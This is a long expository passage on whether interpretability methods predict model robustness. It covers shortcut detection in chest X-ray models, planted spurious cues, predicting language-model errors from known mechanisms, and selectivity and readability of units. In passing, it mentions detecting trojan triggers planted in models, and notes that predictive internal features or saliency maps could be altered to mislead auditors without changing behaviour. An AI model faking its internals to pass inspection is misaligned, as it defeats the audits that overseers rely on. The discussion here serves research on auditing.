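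Even a good result at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and networks could recognise a patient's sex. Some of the performance that remained in the outside test may therefore have come from shortcuts that worked in both places. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from detecting the disease. This may be slightly too strong, because a model can also lose performance if real signs of disease look different on another hospital's machines.

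### When no shortcut is visible

In the horse and COVID-19 cases, researchers saw a suspicious feature and confirmed that the model relied on it. People also infer that a model has no shortcut when a set of maps shows nothing suspicious, but this inference is weaker because brittle models often get clean explanations.

One reason people miss shortcuts is that they look at too few images. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many. If a fifth of horse pictures have a tag, someone who inspects the maps for ten random horse pictures has an 11 per cent chance of seeing no tag. If only one picture in 50 has a tag, the chance is 82 per cent.

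Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the inference by planting shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands, from which a model estimates the age of the bones, as well as X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To the training images of one class they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then checked that the model relied on the cue by adding it to images that the model had placed in other classes. If $f$ is the model and $j$ the class with the cue, the "spurious score" is

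$$P\big(f(x\ \text{with cue})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big),$$

the share of those images that the cue moves into class $j$. They called a model spurious if this share was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The study compared three types of explanation: saliency maps (of four kinds), TCAV, and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly the model's answer depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a particular prediction.

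The maps did fairly well when the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that had one. On hand X-rays, they compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps of the spurious model scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But maps of the normal model, which did not rely on the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Guided backpropagation scored highest for both models. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which would explain the high scores, because a tag has sharp edges whether or not the model uses it.

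An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On such images, the spurious and normal models' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. The maps differed, but they could not highlight a tag that wasn't in the image, and an auditor with only one model would have no second map for comparison. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the spurious and normal models gave similar results. All the saliency methods performed poorly on the blurred background, and TCAV missed it even when the researchers tested for it.

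These scores measure how similar two explanations are, so they don't give an auditor a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. One study came closer to measuring those rates. It asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

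| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the spurious model. Explanations helped the others somewhat, as their median rating for the spurious model was 3 with saliency maps or TCAV and 4 with no explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would not stop a purchase because of it. With influence functions, the median was 3 in every condition, so the ratings did not show which model was faulty.

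*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more positive view, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from models with and without a planted shortcut. A measurable difference would mean that the explanations contain information about the shortcut. Someone with a single model would still have to recognise that information without knowing what to look for.

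Testing more concepts makes it more likely that one of them is the unknown cue. TCAV needs example images of each concept, but *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) describes a method that needs only a written phrase. It converts the phrase into a direction in the network's activations and measures whether a step in that direction would raise the score for a class. Engineers can then test a long list of phrases to see which most affect the model's scores. Nicolson used the method to debug a chest X-ray classifier and to detect trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. The list still has to include the cue, and few people would think to include the exposure settings of one clinic's X-ray machine.

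An auditor can also search the data for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. If one of them can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method can reveal cues that are hard to see on a map, but it shows only what a model could exploit, and again only for cues that somebody has thought of.

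### When a visible cue is not a fault

In the experiment with planted cues, the maps of the normal models highlighted the tag to some extent, so an auditor who trusted the maps would have wrongly flagged a sound model as faulty. Even when a model does use an odd cue, this may not be a flaw.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. After long training, its maps no longer highlighted the flippers. The network had learned to move the ball to a high-scoring switch and nudge the table so that the ball passed back and forth over it, scoring indefinitely. This strategy is correct if the aim is a high score in the video game, but it would fail on a real machine, where a few strong shoves would end the turn. Someone has to decide what counts as playing well, because the maps only show how the network plays.

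An analyst has to work out what a feature in a language model detects before she can decide whether it is suspicious. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine form, and the neuron active for that form might detect either doctors or males. The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, so the masculine translation is valid and would pass an accuracy test.

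Suppose the analyst tries 100 new sentences about male nurses and 100 about female doctors, and the neuron is active for 96 of the nurses and three of the doctors. She can reasonably conclude that it detects males, but the network may still be using a shortcut. The neuron was also active for the doctor with the stethoscope, whom nothing in the sentence identified as male, so some earlier part of the network must have supplied the gender. The network may use the masculine whenever the gender is unknown, or it may infer the gender from the profession. The neuron helped her choose which sentences to test, but she needs the translations to tell which explanation is right. She can replace "doctor" with "nurse" or "teacher" and see which gender the network uses. If nurses become feminine and doctors stay masculine, it is inferring gender from the profession.

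Researchers have also found shortcuts in language models by choosing test inputs carefully, without looking inside the models. Lee and colleagues describe models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On popular datasets, such models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the sentences, so they were evidently using something other than the relation between the two. Lee and colleagues hope that internal methods will eventually find such shortcuts without anyone having to guess them first, but they argue for this without measuring how often it would work.

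### From suspicion to repair

These cases support a particular order of work. Suppose that maps of the pneumonia model highlight the corner of the clinic's X-rays. The team should first write down what result would show that the marker doesn't matter. It then takes 200 general-hospital images that the model calls healthy and makes two copies of each, one with the clinic's marker and one with a blank patch of the same size. A model that relied only on the marker would call all 200 marked copies sick and none of the patched ones. A real model's results would probably be less clear-cut. If the model changed its answer on 60 of the marked copies and two of the patched ones, the marker would be one influence among several.

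That result measures how much the model relies on the marker, but not how much harm this does. The marker model would still be right 90 per cent of the time at the clinic, but it missed all 200 cases at the third hospital. The team therefore also has to measure the model's errors where doctors will use it.

If the team blacks out the markers and retrains the model, it has to cover the same corner in every image. If it covers only the corners that contain a marker, every clinic image will have a black rectangle and no general-hospital image will, so the rectangle becomes the new marker. Even with the same corner covered in every image, the clinic's exposure settings may reveal where an image came from. Some methods train a model to ignore the source of its data, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that these cannot work if all the positive images come from one source and all the negative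 ones from another, because ignoring the source would then mean ignoring the disease. Training a model until its maps look right is also risky, since a network's logit gradients can change while its answers stay the same.

Improving the data is a safer fix. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every institution in a study should supply both positive and negative images, and that clinicians should help identify possible confounders. Janizek added that changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the network's design. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents free software that checks large collections before training and suggests which images to review by hand.

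Retraining produces a new model, so the team has to repeat the marker test, inspect new maps and measure performance at the third hospital again. The team should keep some of that hospital's images out of the repair so that it still has an independent test. If adding the marker no longer changes any answers but the model still finds only 100 of the hospital's 200 cases, the team has removed one shortcut and needs to look for another cause of the misses.

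## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals

A team that has repaired its pneumonia model can test it on held-out images, but has to predict how it will behave on next year's patients. If interpretability signals are evidence about robustness, they should improve such predictions. Researchers can check this by studying a model on familiar inputs, predicting from its internals what it will do on unfamiliar ones, and then running it on those. With enough cases, they can calculate the signal's likelihood ratio.

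### Predicting which answers are right

Huang and colleagues predicted whether individual answers from a language model were correct. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta that is small by current standards. They gave it five tasks and changed the inputs for each in two ways that should not affect how the task is solved.

| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the inputs |
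|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the name that appears only once in a story | Names of ancient Chinese poets; a reworded question |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | A different currency sign; typing errors |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | A Japanese template; worked examples that all come from one country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | Options labelled Alfa to Delta; an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" |
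| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter | A longer passage to identify; a reworded question |

The changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. For each change, Huang and colleagues built a test set in which half of the model's answers were right and half wrong. They graded each prediction method by its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the method scores a random right answer higher than a random wrong one.

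Existing methods mostly use the model's confidence (the probability it gave to the words of its answer) or a probe trained on activations from right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues' methods start from a mechanism that other researchers have already identified. The more successful one, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model used that mechanism to reach a new answer.

1. Take the known mechanism. The model works out the country as it reads the city's name, and later writes that country down.
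2. Find the activations that hold the country, by running distributed alignment search on 10,000 pairs of familiar questions that the model answered correctly.
3. Run the model on the new question, and record its answer and those activations.
4. Copy the activations into the model's runs on several familiar questions. If the new answer came from the usual place, the model should now give that answer in every run.
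5. Score the new answer by the share of runs in which it does.

Suppose the worked examples are all cities in Suriname, and the model then says that Kyoto is in Suriname. The activations for the country may still encode Japan. If so, copying them into a familiar question about Lyon makes the model answer "Japan". This doesn't match "Suriname", so the Suriname answer gets a low score. If the model had originally said "Japan", the two answers would have matched. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing where Kyoto is or having examples of wrong answers.

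Repeating the swap over several familiar questions estimates

$$P(Y\mid V)=\mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y\mid V,B)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the model's answer, $V$ is the value of the copied variable and $B$ is everything else in the network's state. If the answer depends on the variable alone, it survives every change of background. For a task with two variables, such as the two checks on a price, Huang and colleagues test each in turn and treat the other as background.

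Their second method, value probing, takes less compute. They train a small classifier to predict the variable's value from the activations found in step 2, and score a new answer by the highest probability the classifier gives to any value. That probability may be low because the activations lie between those for two known values, or because they are unlike those for any known value.

The table shows the AUC for five of the ten changes. The confidence column gives the best of several versions.

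| Change | Confidence | Probe at the prompt's last word | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Extra multiple-choice option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Longer Harry Potter passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and it raised the average AUC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its advantage was largest where the model was least accurate. When the worked examples in the city task came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89 per cent, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its mistakes equally well, each with an AUC of 0.93. When the examples came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the AUC for confidence fell to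 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. A hospital would want a warning signal that still predicts mistakes well when they become more common, as counterfactual simulation did here.

The method gained little on MMLU, and on the familiar version it did slightly worse than confidence, at 0.79 against 0.81. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions on abstract algebra and international law share only their multiple-choice format. The known mechanism covers the last step, in which the model picks out the position of its chosen option. Checking that step can show whether the model chose in its usual way, but not whether it got the algebra right.

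These scores don't directly show how far to trust a single answer, because most answers in ordinary use are right. With the changed currency sign, the model was right 91 per cent of the time. An AUC of 0.86 is compatible with a cut-off that flags 77 per cent of the wrong answers and 23 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 69 of the 90 wrong ones and 209 of the 910 right ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong. Of the 722 that passed, 97 per cent would be right. That is a useful improvement on 91 per cent, but somebody would have to check the 278 flagged answers.

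### What the method takes for granted

Counterfactual simulation requires a known mechanism, and researchers have found few outside simple tasks. Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge is enough to help, and the results on Harry Potter questions support this to some extent. They note that their way of locating variables assumes they lie along straight directions in activation space, which isn't always true. They had similar success with a 13-billion-parameter model on the familiar version of the city task, but lacked the computing power to run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model.

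A more serious limit is that a high score is evidence of a correct answer only if the model's usual mechanism works on the new inputs. All ten changes left the correct way of solving the task as it was, so using the usual mechanism and being right went together. The marker model, however, could score highly and still be wrong. On a patient from the third hospital, the activations that record the marker hold "absent". Copied into runs on clinic images, they would make the model answer "healthy", as expected from its mechanism. The answer would get a high score, even though the model would miss every case of pneumonia. Counterfactual simulation can therefore reveal that a model has departed from a method that works, but an auditor needs other evidence that the method works on the new inputs.

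It is also uncertain how much of the success comes from using causal features, because counterfactual simulation differs from the older methods in its procedure as well as in the activations it reads. A cleaner comparison uses the same kind of probe at different places in the network. With Chinese names, a probe on the causal variable had an AUC of 0.81, against 0.61 at the last word of the prompt and 0.54 on activations that play no part in the mechanism. With the changed currency sign, the AUCs were 0.69, 0.63 and 0.56. But when Huang and colleagues reworded the question about names, the probe on the uninvolved activations outperformed the one on the causal variable (0.75 against 0.67). For MMLU and Harry Potter, the comparison is almost uninformative because the causal variable is at the last word of the prompt.

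A strong causal role does not guarantee a good prediction. Settings with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally had higher AUCs, but some activations in early layers controlled the model's answers almost completely and still predicted its mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables correctly even when its final answer is wrong, so they do little to distinguish correct answers from mistakes.

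### Predicting which rule a network has learned

An auditor may want to know how a whole model will behave, rather than whether one answer is right. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied this with networks small enough to train by the hundred. They trained 270 transformers, with between one and three layers, to label strings of brackets as true or false. The training strings fitted two different rules:

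- Equal count: the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Nesting: the counts are equal, and no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it.

Every training string satisfied both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, like `(())`, or neither, like `())))`, so a network could label them all correctly using either rule. Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 new strings such as `())(`, which has equal counts but is not properly nested. A network that counts parentheses would label this string true, while one that checks nesting would label it false.

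All 270 networks labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly, yet they disagreed widely on new ones. Sixty-six always applied the counting rule. Twenty-eight followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time, but only three always did. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in production systems, but here the problem is small enough for researchers to see exactly which rules are competing.

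On new strings, eighteen of the one-layer networks answered true if the first bracket was an opening one and false otherwise. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the false ones, so no behavioural test on familiar strings could have found it. Li and colleagues suspect the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to override it on familiar strings but not on others. It appeared only in networks trained without weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks connections a network doesn't need.

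To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at the networks' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much it draws on each position in the input. They measured the attention from the end of the string, where the network outputs its answer. In `())(`, the third bracket is a violation because by that point the string has two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. A head counts as hierarchical if, on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other positions, it cleanly separates the two by giving one group more attention than the other.

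Having a hierarchical head predicted behaviour well. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. However, 32 per cent of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so checking for one would miss them.

The 96 per cent means odds of 24 to 1 that a network follows the nesting rule, after seeing the head. These odds are not a likelihood ratio, because they also depend on how common nesting was among the 180 networks. The head's likelihood ratio was 24 if half of the networks followed the rule, or 12 if two thirds did, since the odds were then already 2 to 1. Either ratio would be strong evidence about another network from the same collection.

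Li and colleagues also tested whether predicting a network's behaviour required examining its internals. They fitted predictors to 150 networks and tested them on the other 120. The presence of a hierarchical head gave an AUC of 0.85, and a few general statistics about attention gave 0.88, but the number of layers, number of heads and weight decay alone gave 0.95. One-layer networks, for example, never learned nesting, so the number of layers was enough to predict how they would behave.

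The order reversed when the researchers held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay and then tried to predict how those networks would behave. The training settings scored 0.54, little better than chance, while the hierarchical head reached 0.73 and the attention statistics 0.75. So the internals added most when the records of how earlier networks behaved no longer applied. But the internals also became less reliable there, so a signal measured on one collection of models may be less reliable on another.

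A second experiment used 79 larger networks, each with six layers, that turn English statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the verb of the main clause to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives the incorrect "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that attended to the main verb just before the network produced the question.

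Fifty-nine of the 79 networks had such a head. Of those 59, 76 per cent mostly used the main-clause rule. Of all the networks that mostly used the rule, 85 per cent had the head.

| | Mostly used the main-clause rule | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Head present | 45 | 14 |
| Head absent | 8 | 12 |

The head was present in 85 per cent of the networks that learned the correct rule and 54 per cent of those that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Finding the head raises the probability that a network learned the correct rule from 67 to 76 per cent, and not finding it lowers the probability to 40 per cent. This is modest evidence, much weaker than for brackets.

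### When the sign is not the cause

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. In an ablation, they forced every head to spread its attention evenly and then measured how well the networks still followed the rule on new strings.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always gave more attention to violations, and networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after ablation, as one would expect. Other heads attended to violations only if the final position in the string was itself a violation. Networks with these heads followed the rule more after ablation, so the heads had hindered rule-following even though they were just as closely associated with nesting as the first type. Disabling heads one at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

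For this experiment, however, Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on new strings, whereas their prediction used heads sorted by behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the switching heads behaved differently on the two kinds of string. When the researchers sorted heads by familiar strings instead, ablation tended to reduce nesting in networks with either type. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and work against it, but not that the signs used for prediction usually did. In the question-forming networks, ablating the predictive heads changed average use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal they found with brackets as "a proof of existence" and not a general result.

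Li and colleagues also compared the effect of ablating heads on familiar strings with the effect on new ones. Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it often changed behaviour on new strings a great deal. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, perhaps partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to correlate with much. Still, an analyst who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar data and fail elsewhere. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list poor performance under a shift in the data as the typical limitation of the whole family of methods.

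A signal is evidence for robustness if it is more common in robust models than in brittle ones, whatever its causal role. Many researchers count an explanation as evidence only if causal interventions support it, which is stricter than likelihood ratios require. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to a different tolerance for painkillers. An anaesthetist can use that link without believing that hair colour affects pain. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that theories are for predicting observations and need not describe hidden structures truly.

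One advantage of a causal finding over a correlation is that an auditor can get it from a single model, which is usually all she has from a supplier. She can intervene on that model and observe the effect, but she can't learn from it alone which features tend to accompany robustness in models of its kind. Li and colleagues could learn what their heads predicted only because they had trained hundreds of similar networks and could see how each one behaved.

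An internal feature that predicts behaviour without causing it may also be easy to fake. The question-forming networks behaved the same without their predictive heads, so a developer could perhaps train such heads into a network that uses the wrong rule. Nobody seems to have tried this, but adding a function to a network's logits can similarly change its saliency maps without changing any of its answers. A team that wants to repair a model also needs to know what causes the fault. Strengthening the switching heads because they were correlated with nesting might have made nesting worse.

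I would not rank causal evidence above predictive evidence in general, or the reverse. The early layers that Huang and colleagues studied had strong effects but predicted little, while the heads that Li and colleagues studied predicted a good deal but sometimes had no effect. A causal account gives a useful reason to expect a prediction to hold in new conditions, but only a check on new inputs can show whether it does.

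### A contest on olympiad problems

Both experiments used small models and simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest to make the same kind of prediction about strong models and hard mathematics. The models are among the best entries to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an annual competition for AI systems. Contestants get a problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem, and predict whether the model will still be right after the change.

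To produce the labels, mathematicians write out the solution of each problem as a short program. One problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for a certain length. With the solution in this form, the organisers can change the sides, compute the new answer and see whether the model finds it. Other changes rename the variables, reword the problem, add typing errors or insert irrelevant information. If $X$ is the problem, $M$ the model and $\Delta$ the type of change, the label is

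$$S(X,M,\Delta)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if } M \text{ is wrong on most variants of } X \text{ under } \Delta,\\ 1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The organisers call a case labelled 0 spurious and one labelled 1 robust, and they plan to leave out cases that aren't clear-cut.

Strong models do fail in this way. In examples that Štefánik and colleagues selected, rewording one problem cut GPT-5.2's success rate from 100 to 60 per cent, and typing errors in another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 30 per cent. However, the label is fairly lenient. A model that still solves 60 per cent of the variants is not wrong on most of them, so it would count as robust unless the organisers dropped the case. One type of change removes a necessary premise, so that the problem no longer has a solution. This tests something other than robustness as this discussion defines it, because a model that repeats its old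 answer has missed a change that matters.

Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple prediction methods on one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A probe on the activations at the last word of the problem was right up to 58.37 ± 7.5 per cent of the time, and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its written reasoning was right 69.23 ± 10.13 per cent of the time.

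If a method makes mistakes equally often on robust and spurious cases, its accuracy $a$ gives the likelihood ratio directly. It calls a robust case robust with probability $a$ and a spurious one robust with probability $1-a$, so

$$\Lambda=\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The table applies this to someone who already thinks it 80 per cent likely that a model's solution is robust.

| Method | Likelihood ratio | Belief after "robust" | Belief after "spurious" |
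|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.4 | 85% | 74% |
| Confidence signals | 2.25 | 90% | 64% |

Neither result would change many decisions. At the low end of its range, the probe is right 51 per cent of the time and barely changes the belief. The confidence signals are right 59 to 79 per cent of the time, which gives ratios of 1.4 to 3.8 and beliefs of 85 to 94 per cent.

The ratio also depends on the assumption of equal error rates. A method that labelled 90 per cent of the robust cases and 52 per cent of the spurious ones "robust" would still be right 69 per cent of the time, but the likelihood ratio of its "robust" verdict would be only 1.7. A method that labelled 48 per cent of the robust cases and 10 per cent of the spurious ones "robust" would have the same accuracy and a ratio of nearly 5. The contest ranks entries by accuracy alone, so an auditor who wanted to use the winning method would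 also need its two error rates.

A good score might also have little to do with mechanisms. The better of the two methods relies on confidence, and the rules allow contestants to use any black-box statistic. A method might also score well by learning to identify the models. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website describes a version of the task with one robust model and one spurious model, where telling them apart would be enough to win. The fuller plan reduces this risk by using at least eight models and labelling each problem separately, but if one model is usually robust, identifying it still helps. The private test set will have about 240 cases drawn from only 30 problems, so it contains less independent information than its size suggests.

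Like other signals, these methods would be most useful where direct testing is impossible, such as on problems with unknown answers, but the contest can't measure their accuracy there. Entries are due by 25 October 2026, according to the website, and Štefánik and colleagues plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December. They also plan to report accuracy for each model and each type of change, which should show whether the best entries do more than recognise a model that usually succeeds.

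## Cases where interpretability and performance diverge

Li and colleagues found that the presence of certain attention heads predicted how a question-forming network would behave, yet disabling those heads hardly changed its behaviour. Similarly, some units in image classifiers are very easy to describe, but removing them has little effect on the network's performance.

### Units with an obvious meaning

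A unit in an image classifier may respond strongly to one class, such as horses, and weakly to everything else. An analyst can label it a horse detector, and it is tempting to suppose that the network uses it to recognise horses. The class selectivity index measures how far a unit favours one class:

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on horses and 0.1 on other images has an index of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class has an index of 0.

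In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues disabled units in trained networks and measured how much performance fell. In a network trained on MNIST digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from disabling it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so disabling a more selective unit tended to do less harm.

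Morcos and colleagues found that a different internal measurement did track performance, and it can be calculated without knowing what any unit means. They disabled more and more units in random order and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. Accuracy fell sooner in networks that had memorised shuffled labels than in networks that had learned real patterns. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with various settings, resistance to losing units had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

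Ablation can understate the importance of a unit, because a network with five horse detectors loses little when it loses one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that removed many units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, controlled selectivity during training by minimising

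$$H(y,\hat y)-\alpha\,\overline{SI},$$

where $H$ is the usual training loss and $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it.

Without the extra term, a ResNet18 trained on a small version of ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.57 per cent of test images correctly. With $\alpha=-1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. Accuracy was no worse than without the term even when selectivity was reduced to 0.12, and was harmed only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at $\alpha=5$ accuracy was about 25 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the selectivity of a smaller network could be reduced by 95 per cent with a two-point drop in accuracy.

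Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether the penalised networks had kept their horse detectors as combinations of several units, which the index would miss. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too. They studied only convolutional networks that classify images. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the early epochs, the first passes through the training data, so a network may need selective units early in training and have little use for them afterwards.

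The effect of selectivity on robustness depends on how the images are changed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested similar networks on images with natural-looking corruptions. Reducing selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy on these images from 13.5 to 17 per cent and improved it for all 15 types of corruption. But it also made the networks easier to fool with adversarial changes. The attacks were gradient-based, and such attacks can fail for reasons other than robustness, as they did against distillation. A network with many units that clearly detect a single class may therefore resist attacks better than a less selective network but be less accurate on naturally corrupted images.

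### Better classifiers that are no easier to read

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that scale alone did not make a network's units clearer, even though larger networks have more room to give each feature its own unit. The study compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units.

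When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly between two new images about 80 per cent of the time for every model, although the models' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The 80 per cent figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, people did much worse. They had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme cases, which are a small part of its behaviour.

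Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. People can answer correctly by working out what a unit does not respond to. If the weakly activating examples show corn and so does one of the new images, the other is probably the right choice. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should then have had to guess, scoring 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had the higher score in the original study, 83 per cent against 80, but its gain over the new baseline is smaller, 23 points against 27. The result that scale brings no large improvement may well survive this correction, but the small differences between the nine models now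 mean very little.

Colin and colleagues used a different test, in which people see examples of a feature and then click where they think it is active in a new image. They extracted the features from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders. A model trained on labelled images scored 86, where chance is 50. Four foundation models of the same size, which learn from broad data for use in many tasks, scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, one of these foundation models, even though it had the lowest score in the clicking test.

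Six models are too few to support the study's conclusion that readability and performance are unrelated. With a sample that small, only a correlation stronger than about 0.8 would be statistically significant, and the correlation between clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48. The data are compatible with either no relation or a moderate trade-off. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses computed measures of readability, which differed strongly between models. It suggests a positive relation for convolutional networks, since the smaller, weaker ones usually had lower scores.

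An auditor can't infer from readable features that a model is accurate, or vice versa. But readability affects how much she can learn from an inspection. If a model's features are too diffuse for anyone to identify, she is likely to miss a shortcut, so finding none should barely raise her confidence that the model doesn't use one.

### Tidy and untidy networks

Two networks can give the same outputs but be organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. Recording one hidden unit's activation at every position also produces an image, which shows what that unit does.

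Kumar and colleagues compare two networks that draw the same skull. The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They trained the second by ordinary gradient descent to copy the first network's picture. Adjusting a single weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, whereas adjusting weights in the trained copy mostly spoils the picture. They call the copy's organisation fractured, because separate mechanisms handle what should be one idea, and entangled, because mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with one another. Their ideal is a "unified factored representation", in which each regularity appears once and independent regularities stay separate.

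They suggest that fractured networks may generalise worse where training examples are sparse, and predict that these networks will be less creative and slower to learn new things. The skulls could not have confirmed the effect on generalisation, because the picture already shows the network's output at every position, leaving no unfamiliar input on which the copy could go wrong. The comparison shows that networks with identical behaviour can have different internals, and that the internals affect what happens when somebody changes the weights.

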